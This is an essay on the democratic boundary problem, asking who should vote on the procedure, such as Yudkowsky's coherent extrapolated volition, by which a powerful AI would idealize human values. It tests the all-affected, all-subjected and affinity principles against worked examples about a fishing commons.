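# Who should vote on how an AI idealizes human values: the democratic boundary problem

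## What would be voted on, and why the voters are not given in advance

Value idealization means working out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up as a possible way to decide what a machine far more capable than its makers should try to bring about. People's present wishes would be a poor guide for such a machine because they rest partly on factual mistakes, they conflict, and people later regret some of them. Idealized wishes might be a better guide, but there are several procedures for idealizing the values of many people, they can give different results, and no developer has an obvious right to pick one for everybody else. One suggestion is a ratification vote, in which the public would choose a procedure from a list and the developers would then adopt it.

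A vote needs an electorate, a definite set of people entitled to vote. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to it the boundary problem. Most elections use an electorate that has already been defined. A country that holds a referendum, for example, already has citizens, a voting age and a register. A vote on how an AI should idealize human values would start with none of these, and the winning procedure could shape the lives of people in every country, including people not yet born.

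### Value idealization and CEV

A woman asks a friend to bring her orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds no orange juice but sees lemonade, guesses that she would ask for lemonade if she knew what was there, and brings it. The example comes from *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. It is a complete idealization, because the friend starts with a model of the woman's mind, changes only the knowledge in that model, and predicts what she would then want.

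Besides added knowledge, the Arbital entry also includes considering more arguments and gaining self-knowledge and some self-control. Someone who wants revenge might give it up after a long discussion of what revenge does to a civilization over time. Someone who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of kindness, might change her mind after seeing how much bitterness towards the wearers lay behind that wish. These changes go further than the one in the lemonade example, and the person as she is today might object to them.

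The best-known plan for doing this for a whole species is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI begin from what humankind would wish if people had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. The lemonade case illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster also covers thinking better: a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week, see a simpler way and prefer it. Being more the people we wished we were deals with desires that people disown, as when a man wants to kill out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing. Growing up farther together accounts for how people change one another's minds, sometimes for the better. Yudkowsky therefore did not want the AI to predict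 who you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell".

The word "coherent" means that the AI acts only where the idealized wishes agree. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone would still want to avoid destruction by a runaway machine, so the AI should prevent it, but no amount of reflection would bring people to agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, settled one among 10%. He also wrote that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and that steering the world into one narrow future should take more consensus than ruling one out. Before he finished the paper, he reconsidered and decided that these rules might belong in a pleasant world the AI could later create, and not necessarily in its starting instructions.

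CEV is a starting procedure that may rewrite or replace itself once it has worked out what people would want, so voters who ratified it would be approving a first step without being able to inspect the later ones. The first step still matters a great deal. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different end states, each the best by its own standard.

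CEV includes no public vote. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea for the present because what people decide often differs from what they would want on reflection. He expected voting to take over once people had grown wise enough to close that gap. The closest his paper comes to ratification is a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Even this troubled him, because an American of 1800 shown the America of 2000 would have recoiled from much of it, including changes that we consider moral progress.

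A vote on procedures avoids part of that difficulty, since the voters would judge a method before seeing its output. The Arbital entry compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree to settle the question by experiment, and adds that agreeing is easier before they know the answer. The comparison is imperfect because scientists share a fairly definite idea of a good experiment, while people who disagree about values may also disagree about which changes to a mind count as improvements.

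### Two procedures

Two simplified procedures illustrate that disagreement. Procedure A idealizes each person separately. Procedure B idealizes people as members of their communities, modelling how a congregation, a town or a nation would learn and argue together. Both then combine the results. CEV is closer to B, with humankind as a single community.

Suppose 100 people must live under a single rule for a stretch of coast, and they choose it by simple majority after their values have been idealized. Forty belong to a fishing community that has always held its grounds in common, and sixty live elsewhere. Two idealization procedures, A and B, start from the same values for each person. Under either one, 35 of the sixty would divide the coast into private plots and 25 would keep it common. Procedure A idealizes the forty fishers one at a time. Each learns the relevant economics and thinks over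 her own position, and twenty come to prefer a plot of their own, so private plots win by 55 to 45. Procedure B idealizes the forty together. They learn the same economics, but they also argue it through with their neighbours and consider what division would do to the town. All forty stay with the commons, which wins by 65 to 35.

Procedure A lets a dissenter work out what she thinks away from her neighbours, and it requires no list of communities. Procedure B recognizes that many values exist only in company; a person who reflects alone on whether to keep a shared practice has already lost part of that practice. But B requires someone to sort people into communities, and most people belong to several, while some would like to leave the one they are in. Yudkowsky admitted that social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though he thought individual wishes were no easier.

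Yudkowsky also considered a more individualist approach, in which the AI would grant each person their own idealized wish and never form a collective one. He rejected it as a starting point because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, since separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules under which they interact. Procedure A avoids this problem because it combines people's values in the end, but it still raises his other worry, that somebody must first say what counts as an individual. His hard cases were infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose wishes, if idealized strictly one by one, might not include anything the rest of us would recognise as help.

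### Voters, the extrapolation base and the people protected

Any such procedure takes the values of some group of people as its input. Arbital calls this group the extrapolation base. It can differ from the group that votes, and both can differ from the group whose welfare the outcome protects. People arguing about who "counts" often switch between these groups.

People can be in the base without being voters. Arbital's proposed base is everyone now alive, including very young children and members of uncontacted tribes, who could not vote on anything to do with AI. The entry's reasons are that these people will live in the resulting future, that their relatives might be offended if they were left out, and that ignoring the living because they are powerless seems worse than ignoring the dead.

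A person can also vote and then be left out of the base. Suppose a woman of ninety votes in the ratification and dies a year before the AI begins its work. A base made up of the living excludes her, as it excludes the physicist Leo Szilard, Arbital's example of a dead person whom the living might later choose to include.

Someone born in 2090 would belong to neither group, and may have the largest stake in being protected. Yudkowsky's starting procedure consults "those billions now in existence", but his reasons for caution included the trillions or more who might follow them. Animals are in a similar position. Arbital argues for leaving mammals out of the base because their protection does not depend on being in it. If most people care little either way, a small minority strongly opposed to cruelty could prevail. Yudkowsky would likewise have let idealized humanity decide whether chimpanzees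 should become citizens.

Being included in the base does not guarantee protection either. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, showed this for one way of combining values, in which representatives of different people bargain and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person gets everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other 99%, failing to agree then has an expected value of about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for being left unharmed, even though all their values were counted. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the argument and agreed that the bargaining must not use this random choice as its starting point.

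So an argument for including someone in one group doesn't by itself justify including them in the others. Animals' ability to suffer is a reason to protect them, but little reason to give them a vote. Similarly, if a child's values belong in the base, it doesn't follow that she, or an adult on her behalf, should vote on the procedure.

### The boundary problem in Dahl and Whelan

The American political scientist Robert Dahl observed in 1970 that the question of who legitimately makes up "the people", and so may govern themselves, had been "almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers who write about democracy". Arrhenius quotes the remark in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* and finds the same gap in standard definitions of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote but did not say whose vote that was.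 The Danish jurist Alf Ross defined it partly by the share of the people who may vote, which presupposes a count of the people.

Frederick Whelan, who gave the problem its usual name in 1983, argued that democracy cannot solve it. Democracy, he said, is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes the group and cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". A preliminary vote on membership would need voters of its own. Whelan thought this should moderate claims that democracy is the only source of legitimate public decisions. Those who want a ratification vote make a claim of that sort, since the vote is meant to give one procedure an authority that a developer's own choice would lack.

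A properly counted vote may not settle a dispute if people disagree about who should have voted. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the UK government represented voters in Great Britain. Arrhenius points out that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have dismissed either as gerrymandering. They could disagree about this even if both were sincere democrats. Similarly, only residents of the city of Stockholm voted in its referendum on congestion charges, but many people thought that suburban commuters who regularly drove in should have voted too.

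Arrhenius (2004) imagines a starker case in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. The United States plans a nuclear test and asks its citizens to choose between a site in Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, and a site near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. They choose the border site. If existing territory defines the electorate, nothing is wrong with the procedure, even though the people the fallout will kill had no vote. A ratification held only in the country where a developer has its offices would also exclude people affected by the result, though the harm to them would be far less certain.

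Arrhenius nevertheless rejects Whelan's conclusion. He separates democracy as a practical method of deciding from democracy as an ideal. A method is justified by some further aim, and that aim should also determine who votes. A utilitarian, for instance, would distribute votes in whatever way most increases total welfare. The method's inability to determine its own voters is therefore no objection to it. As for the ideal, Arrhenius thinks democratic thought already contains a criterion for who should vote, based on who is affected by a decision. Dahl did not believe that democratic ideas could yield a definite answer. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, goes further and calls the search for one general democratic principle misguided, because democracy is itself only one answer to the question of who should decide, justified in some circumstances and by several different values.

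Arrhenius's distinction answers Whelan's complaint about the method, but it helps less with this ballot. People must agree on the ideal the vote is meant to serve before they can use his approach to identify the voters, and their disagreement about ideals is part of the reason anyone would ask them to choose between procedures A and B.

### Present demands for public consent

As of early December 2026, nobody has held or scheduled a vote on any procedure for idealizing values. There is, however, a broader demand that the public consent to very powerful AI in the first place. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable,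 and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define the public, set a threshold for "strong" or specify how to measure buy-in.

Others have chosen which public to consult. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a news report on the statement, gave an American figure in its subheading, that 30% of the American public thought superhuman AI should never be developed. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory wanted superintelligence developed only under a global consensus, because otherwise everyone would share the risks but only some would share the gains. A developer could have the American public's support without a global consensus.

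The calls made in 2026 are no more definite. In *Crossed Wires*, a Daily Maverick column written the week after an AI summit in Delhi, Steven Boykey Sidley complained that AI systems had been deployed to billions of people without a referendum, and urged that "we need to put it to the vote". He quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris asking whether anyone had consulted eight billion people, but did not say whether all eight billion should vote, and he admitted he had "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* predicts that "the public" would vote to end the whole enterprise, shortly after citing a survey of US adults, who are about 3% of humankind. An undated petition, *We Did Not Consent*, calls on both national and global institutions to hold "referendum-style processes", which could mean one global electorate or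 dozens of national ones.

Some researchers would include everyone among the voters. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, they argue that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity is an impermissible imposition. On the other side, Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, reported in late November that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic conceded that "no one" had elected him, and gave his reasons why voters should not decide AI's future.

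The most specific proposal is for a citizens' assembly instead of a referendum. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which Landemore (2026) wrote with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its subject would be how fast AI advances, not whose values an AI should idealize or how. An assembly needs far fewer participants than a referendum, but its organisers would still have to decide which differences among people it must reflect, and in what proportions.

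## Choosing a rule of inclusion: people affected, people subjected, or members of a community

Theorists have proposed three main rules for deciding who belongs in an electorate. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom it binds or coerces, and the affinity principle includes people who already share a nation, a culture or a political community. These rules often select the same people, because a country's laws mostly bind and affect the people who live there. They select different people when the decision is about a fishing quota, an example from *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007). The quota binds only the country's own fishermen, but the all-affected principle would also include the foreign fishermen it affects. The affinity principle would include an inland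 bank clerk who shares the domestic fishermen's nationality, even though the quota hardly affects him.

### From people actually affected to people possibly affected

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl thought it very probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might give people a vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

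Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, reached the principle by asking why shared territory or history should matter in deciding who belongs to an electorate. He answered that neighbours, and people with a common past, usually have linked interests. But some neighbours' interests are barely linked, while some distant strangers' interests are closely linked, so he concluded that the electorate should be defined directly by those interests.

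Goodin argued that it is incoherent to apply the principle by giving the vote to the people actually affected, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who the voters are. Suppose procedure A, which idealizes people one at a time, would change life only on the coast, by dividing the common fishing grounds into private plots. Procedure B, which idealizes people as members of communities, would change life only inland, by turning private pasture into a commons. Suppose also that neither group wants the change to its own life. Then no electorate matches the people its decision affects. If the people on the coast vote alone, they pick B, which affects only the inlanders. If the inlanders vote alone, they pick A, which affects only the people on the coast. If both groups vote, the decision leaves one of them unaffected.

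Identifying the people affected is harder in a vote on procedures than in an ordinary vote. Neither procedure's output is known in advance, so nobody could even estimate which people the winning one would actually affect, and the organisers could draw up the electoral roll only after the AI had acted.

Goodin avoids the circularity by giving a vote to everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, meaning anyone whose position would change from the present under at least one possible result. Who may vote then depends on the options on the ballot and no longer on the result. In the example, people on the coast and people inland would both vote. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds this approach more natural even apart from that problem. If one option would change only one person's situation and the other option only another's, most of us would say that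 the choice concerns them both.

But somebody has to decide what is on the ballot. Imagine a mountain valley that procedures A and B would both leave as it is, while procedure C would give its people back land they lost a century ago. If only A and B are on the ballot, the valley's people are unaffected, so they have no vote and no way to ask for C. An organiser could exclude them by leaving C off the ballot. Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone who could be affected by "any proposal or any proposal for proposals", which excludes hardly anyone because it covers every possible ballot. Lagerspetz explains that any dollar or hour could have been spent on something else, so everyone who might have benefited has an interest in how it is spent. Goodin accepted the consequence of giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

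Moving from one ballot to all possible ballots changes less in a ratification vote than in ordinary politics. If a very powerful AI will act worldwide on whatever the winning procedure produces, A and B already affect nearly everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot vote. If the AI could act only on one stretch of coast, the electorate for that one ballot would be the hundred people who live under its rule and perhaps their customers. The rest of the world would get a vote only if all possible ballots counted.

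Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to stop short of Goodin's conclusion by giving a vote only to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. An AI developer might have the capacity to change everyone's life but no legal authority to do so, in which case the rule, read literally, gives nobody a vote. Without the condition about legal authority, the rule would include nearly everyone, since people can foresee that the developer's AI would affect the whole world even if they cannot foresee how.

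Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, instead narrows the interests that count. He includes only effects on people's ability to develop themselves and to govern their own lives, so missing a new film because the cinema is full gives nobody a claim. This removes many trivial cases but not the choice between A and B, because a procedure that determines which of a person's wishes an AI will act on directly affects how far she governs her own life.

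### When an electorate includes too many people

Critics usually object that Goodin's conclusion includes too many people. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but in which a million others may also vote, so the million could outvote the thousand. Goodin had already argued against this kind of worry that extra voters do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random, their votes would cancel out, and the people with a stake would determine the result.

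The arithmetic does not support Goodin. If a million unaffected people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be around 1,000 votes, the square root of a million, which is as large as the whole affected group. If that group splits 600 to 400, the coin-tossers will overturn its 200-vote majority about 42% of the time. Even if the group is unanimous, it will lose about one time in six. Lagerspetz adds that real voters without a stake don't vote at random, because they act on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or "nosy" preferences about how other people should live. He also points out that if Goodin were right, no region would ever have a reason to seek self-government, because letting the whole country vote on its affairs would do it no harm.

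This complaint assumes that the decision leaves many people unaffected. A vote on how a worldwide AI should idealize human values would leave few people unaffected, if any. One can therefore reject Goodin's general conclusion, and deny that Peruvians should vote on rubbish collection in Oxford, while still thinking that they should vote on the AI. The complaint still has some merit where stakes are very unequal, as they are between the forty fishers and some of the sixty people who live away from the coast, but this is more a reason to weight votes differently than to exclude anyone from voting.

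Another of Lagerspetz's objections is harder to answer: the all-affected principle contains no measure of how close an electorate comes to the ideal. Lagerspetz denies that, if a vote of all humankind proves impossible, the next best electorate must be the largest feasible one, such as the citizens of the developer's country rather than the residents of its home city. The reasons against the world vote may also be reasons against the national one. A vote in a country of 330 million people would leave out about 96% of those affected. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would leave out nearly all of them, yet many of us would think the sample came closer to the ideal.

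### People whom the decision binds or coerces

Olympe de Gouges, an early feminist, declared during the French Revolution that if women had a right to enter the scaffold, they should also have a right to enter the legislature. Lagerspetz quotes her as appealing to the all-subjected principle, which he links closely to the historical growth of the franchise. Women in her time had to obey the law and were punished if they refused, so it did more than affect their interests.

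Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues for the principle from personal autonomy. He follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person has the mental capacity to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion sometimes damages the capacity and sometimes leaves too few options, but it always invades independence. A slave whose master allows him plenty of good options is still subject to his master's will. Anyone who coerces people therefore owes them a justification.

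Abizadeh thinks liberals and democrats disagree about how the exercise of power must be justified. Liberals require only that it could in principle be justifiable to each person as free and equal, while democrats require that the people subject to power actually take part in deciding how others may use it. He applies the democratic standard to border control. A state uses guards, fences and threats of punishment against foreigners as well as citizens, so it owes both of them a say, and he concludes that the electorate is "in principle unbounded". His argument relies on coercion, which is a narrower test than the all-affected principle but still includes people outside the border.

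Abizadeh's distinction applies to an AI that acts on what people would want after reflection. Its makers can offer the liberal justification by telling each person that she would have agreed. But he holds that laws may meet the liberal test and still lack democratic legitimacy if they are "the edicts of an enlightened autocrat". So on his view, even a perfectly accurate idealization would not remove the need for a vote, and everyone the AI coerces would be entitled to take part.

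If being coerced gives people a claim to vote, the number of voters depends on what counts as coercion. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, the Oxford political theorist David Miller replied to Abizadeh that preventing someone from doing something is different from coercing them, need not undermine their autonomy, and gives them no democratic claim. Miller was writing about borders, but his argument would apply to an AI too. If the AI quietly made it impossible for a rival developer to build a second machine of its kind, Miller could call that prevention, whereas a threat to seize the rival's house would be coercion. Abizadeh's definition covers both, because it includes any act that deliberately takes away an option in advance. He defended his position on foreigners in a reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010).

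Goodin (2024) argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the all-subjected principle also leads to a vast electorate. States claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency or plans terrorism against them, so their laws already apply to most of humankind. Miller (2020), by contrast, argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that subjection gives a person a claim to a vote only if it shapes their life by opening some options and closing others. Few people even know that foreign counterfeiting and terrorism laws apply to them. By Miller's standard, an AI that only blocked runaway machines might subject hardly anyone, while one that divided the fishing grounds would certainly subject the fishers.

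### Whether an AI's values can coerce people

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the values built into an AI can coerce the people who use it. They first distinguish coercion from authority, which involves commands that give people reasons to act. An AI can restrict what people do without commanding them, as a self-driving car does if it will not exceed a certain speed.

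Their main example is a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the norms its makers gave it. They argue that if anyone coerces the shopper, it is the person or organisation that chose those norms, and the AI is only the means. An abusive partner can similarly coerce someone by means of her bank account, by limiting what she can do with it.

Whether the makers coerce the shopper depends on her alternatives. If she can easily buy the meat herself, or use an assistant with different values, her position is like that of a customer in a vegan supermarket. But if the makers' assistant has become the standard way to shop, and doing without it would leave her much worse off, the makers may well be coercing her. One way to prevent coercion without a vote is to make sure that several AIs with different values are always available for every purpose.

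The AI put to a ratification vote would probably offer no such escape, because it would act for everyone on one combined set of idealized wishes, and nobody could switch to an AI with another set. Steingrüber and Baum discuss people who use an AI, so their test also needs extending to people who don't. A fisher who has never touched a computer can't avoid a division of the coast any more than a neighbour who talks to the AI every day can. If the AI enforces the new plots, the people who chose the procedure coerce both of them.

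Much of what such an AI did would not be coercive. If it designed a cheaper boat, it would affect the fishers without forcing anything on them. But doing what a person would want after reflection can still coerce her, because she does not want it yet, though a defender of idealization might disagree. Under procedure A, twenty of the forty fishers would come to prefer a plot of their own. If the AI fences the coast partly because of that prediction, all forty will face a fence they now oppose, including the twenty whom no amount of reflection would have persuaded.

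Steingrüber and Baum do not think that coercion alone makes the case for a democratic procedure. Anyone who argues from coercion must also show that people can be coerced through an AI's values, that this would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that expert judgement could not avoid or justify it just as well. Steingrüber and Baum raise difficulties for each claim. Experts might, for example, use a rule designed for moral uncertainty, which weights competing ethical theories and picks the action with the highest weighted value. A democratic procedure also rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be free and equal. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject these, so the procedure needs a justification from outside itself. Therefore, if a vote is the right way to justify an AI's power over people, the all-subjected principle implies that the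 voters should be the people under that power, but it does not establish that a vote is the right way.

### Members of a political community

Goodin and Abizadeh derive an electorate from what a decision does to people, whereas Sarah Song and David Miller start with what a group of voters needs in order to govern itself. Song argues in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012) that political equality is part of the meaning of democracy. It requires equal rights and real opportunities to influence decisions, which depend on people's money, knowledge and motivation. Solidarity, which involves giving other people's interests some weight for their own sake, is not part of the meaning, but democracy works badly without it. Voters who lack solidarity have little reason to moderate their demands or to support the welfare programmes that enable poorer people to take part in politics. Miller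 adds that solidarity leads people to obey laws they dislike, because they expect others to do the same.

Song argues that the territorial state meets these needs better than the alternatives. It enforces equal rights, gives trust time to develop, and makes clear to whom representatives must answer. She notes that turnout is highest in very small countries, such as Malta, and sees this as some support for the old idea that civic ties loosen as a people grows. A worldwide electorate would have weak ties, and one assembled afresh for each decision would have even weaker ones. Song agrees with defenders of the affinity principle that voters need some connection to each other besides the decision in front of them, but she does not defend the principle itself, since she does not require a shared nationality.

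Miller's case for a stable electorate depends on repeated voting. In a single vote, the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over many votes, people with overlapping interests will each be on the winning side fairly often, and in that sense their influence is equal. Goodin similarly argues that equal votes are fair when a body decides many different matters, because a person who cares greatly about some will care little about others. This balancing may fail in a body with a single purpose.

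A ratification vote would happen once, on one subject, and the losing side might never get another chance to win. This is a serious objection to a global electorate, but it also applies to a national one. Citizens of a single country are used to compromising with each other, which might help them treat the fishers on their own coast fairly. They would have no such history with fishers abroad who must live under the same AI. Solidarity among voters therefore does much less to make the result fair when most of the people who bear it are not voters.

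Miller distinguishes the constituency (the people who decide) from the domain (where and to whom the decision applies) and the scope (the issues it may cover). When these do not fit together, he suggests, we can change any of them, so the electorate need not be enlarged. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and that does not make it undemocratic. A national electorate might then be entitled to choose between A and B for an AI that acted only inside the country, or only on certain subjects. The suggestion is good for limited systems but less useful for an AI meant to stop runaway machines from destroying everyone, because it could not do that in one country alone.

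Critics also doubt that membership is the right criterion. Goodin thinks living near each other mattered only because neighbours used to interact more often, more deeply, over more subjects and with more certainty than other people. In a closed country, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, a rule based on nearness would have picked out the same people as the all-affected and all-subjected principles. Where distant people now interact as closely as neighbours once did, he would add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which they could all vote. Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and Its Kin*, objects to cultural nationalism in particular. Nationalists want a culture to define the people before politics begins, but nobody can fix a culture's boundaries beforehand, and he argues that nationalists end up falling back on ethnicity. Procedure B has a similar difficulty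 with its list of communities.

Song suggests taking outsiders into account through treaties in which states agree to limit their effects on each other, foreign representatives who may speak in a legislature but not vote, and forums of randomly selected citizens from the countries concerned. Whether any of these is enough depends on whether outsiders have a right to vote.

### Whether a stake gives a right to vote

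Miller argues that being affected by a decision often does not give someone a claim to help make it. A selection committee must consider each applicant fairly, but nobody would put the applicants on the committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but they have no claim to help award it. He concludes that people can generally demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. He also doubts that a vote reliably protects anyone. If the sixty people away from the coast all favour procedure A and the forty fishers all favour B, admitting the fishers changes the result from 60–0 to 60–40, and A still wins.

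Both of his examples depend on an impartial decision-maker. The committee members do not want the job, and the government is not bidding for its own contract. A decision that reaches all humankind has no disinterested parties. The developer resembles a bidder who also sits on the committee, since its staff will live under the procedure they choose and may profit from it. An appointment can also be judged by who would do the job best, a standard that does not depend on the applicants' wishes. People want a vote on A and B largely because they don't agree on any such standard.

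The point about due consideration is harder to dismiss, because idealization is a way of considering people's interests. The AI would examine the values of each person in the extrapolation base, the group whose values it takes as input, far more thoroughly than any committee examines an application. One might reasonably tell such a person that she doesn't need a vote as well. But A and B differ over what it takes to consider her properly. If a fisher believes that her values exist only in the company of her neighbours, then idealizing her alone fails to consider those values. Assuring her that the winning procedure has properly considered her interests would assume an answer to the question being voted on.

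In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) gives a different reason for denying outsiders a vote. He argues that voting is a way for a group to act together, and that a group, like an individual, may do as it chooses so long as it does not injure others. A man may redecorate his house without consulting his neighbors, for example, but may not start a fire that endangers theirs. Members of a group can fairly impose burdens on each other because each has a chance to get their way later. Outsiders have no such chance, so the group must either avoid harming them or compensate them. Goodin treats compensation as an inferior substitute for a vote, whereas Saunders (2008), in *GPTW: Defining the Demos*, considers it the ideal.

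Fung and Gray illustrate the all-affected principle with a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which makes the climate milder in some countries and brings worse storms to others. Under the principle, everyone in the world should have a say. Saunders could reply that people in the stormier countries need the billionaire to stop or to pay for the damage, rather than a vote in Texas.

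Compensation is harder to work out when the dispute is about values. Paying the fishers for the loss of their commons requires judging how much they have lost. If procedure A is right, twenty of the forty would on reflection prefer a plot of their own, so those twenty have lost nothing and may have gained. If procedure B is right, all forty would have kept the commons and have lost a great deal. Nobody can calculate the payment without first choosing between the procedures.

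Saunders writes that democracy does not require a wider franchise "unless injuries cannot be avoided". With a worldwide AI, any procedure will leave some people worse off than another would have, but the developers could avoid these injuries by not building the AI. Saunders's rule would then forbid the project without giving outsiders a vote on it. The exception applies only if someone is going to build such an AI anyway, or if doing without it would also injure people, such as patients it would have cured. In either case, everyone who is capable of voting and whom the AI might injure has a claim to vote, so Saunders's electorate would be much like Goodin's.

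### Valentini's case against a single principle

Valentini thinks that all three principles fail as general rules. She separates who should decide from how they should decide and what the right decision is. Being affected usually matters to how people should decide. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman's choice of husband may deeply affect the suitors she rejects, which is a reason for her to be considerate but gives them no vote. Being subjected to a decision does not guarantee a say in it either. The police may force an intruder out of someone's flat although he had no part in the decision to exclude him, and a teacher may set an exam without asking her pupils to approve it. Valentini treats affinity as a sign that people have the trust and common interests that democratic institutions need, not as a reason why they in particular should decide.

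Valentini, an Italian then living in Britain, also tested the principles on two votes in 2016 from which she was excluded. She thought the US presidential election mattered more to her than the referendum on leaving the European Union, because she could escape Brexit's effects by moving elsewhere, as she later did. American and British laws both applied to her in much the same way. She felt closer to Britain, but she had never resented having no vote in its national elections. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. Her explanation is partly that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, while a US election open to the whole world is not feasible. The referendum also threatened to change, without her agreement, the terms on which she had moved to Britain.

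These considerations conflict for a ratification vote. A vote of all humankind would be much harder to hold than a referendum with some extra residents on the roll. But an AI that acts on one set of idealized values would change the conditions everyone lives under, and nobody could move away from it. Valentini offers no general way to weigh these considerations against each other, and people who disagree about A and B are likely to disagree about how to weigh them too.

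Valentini's counterexamples are less damaging if being affected or coerced is treated as a reason for having a vote, though not a sufficient one in every case. In the cases of the marriage, the flat and the classroom, someone already has a right or a role that explains why the decision is theirs. Defenders of the all-affected principle make much the same reply when they say that it applies only within the limits of individual and group rights. Valentini answers that several arrangements can be acceptable even within those limits. A university department, for instance, may appoint staff by a vote of all its members or through a small committee. That is a fair point about departments, whose members mostly accept the university's purpose and trust their colleagues to serve it. But no developer or government has a prior right to choose the values on which an AI will act for everyone, and no comparable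 trust exists between them and the rest of humankind. Being affected and being coerced therefore both seem good reasons for having a vote on those values.

The table applies each rule to a ballot between A and B for an AI that would act worldwide.

| Rule | Who may vote | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All actually affected | No definite group, since the roll depends on the result | Options that all affect the same people |
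| All possibly affected by A or B | Nearly everyone able to vote | An AI that can act in only one place |
| All possibly affected by any ballot (Goodin) | Virtually everyone able to vote | Nothing, though Goodin accepts that it is impractical |
| All subjected (Abizadeh) | Everyone whom the AI can coerce, including people who never use it | A free choice among AIs with different values, or an AI that enforces nothing |
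| Affinity, or membership of a state (Song, Miller) | Members of one political community; outsiders may have a voice without a vote | Comparable trust and shared institutions across borders |
| Protection from harm (Saunders) | Whichever group is acting; outsiders only if injury to them is unavoidable | Whether not building the AI is a real option |
| No single principle (Valentini) | Whoever the relevant values and practical limits favour | How feasible a worldwide vote is, and whose terms of life the AI would change |

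## Deciding who may vote on who may vote

Suppose the organisers of a ratification vote disagree about whether to invite only the citizens of the developer's country or every adult in the world. They might hold a preliminary vote to decide, but they would disagree in the same way about who may take part in it. A vote to settle that disagreement would raise the same problem, and so on without end. This regress is separate from Goodin's puzzle about whom a decision affects, because it arises even if everyone agrees that the AI will affect the whole world.

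An inherited electorate that people accept would stop the regress. *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) quotes Whelan's remark that democracy is practicable only where people accept a "historically given solution" to the boundary problem. A worldwide ratification vote has no such solution.

### Electorates that vote for themselves

The regress would be harmless if every plausible electorate gave the same answer, but the answer can depend on whom the organisers ask, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the world has 1,000 people, 40 of whom live in the developer's country. Of those 40, 24 want only their own country to vote and 16 want the whole world to vote. Of the 960 people abroad, 784 want a world vote and 176 would leave the matter to the developer's country, perhaps because they trust its elections more than their own. If the organisers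 ask only the developer's country, a national vote wins by 24 to 16 (60%), but if they ask everyone, a world vote wins by 800 to 200 (80%).

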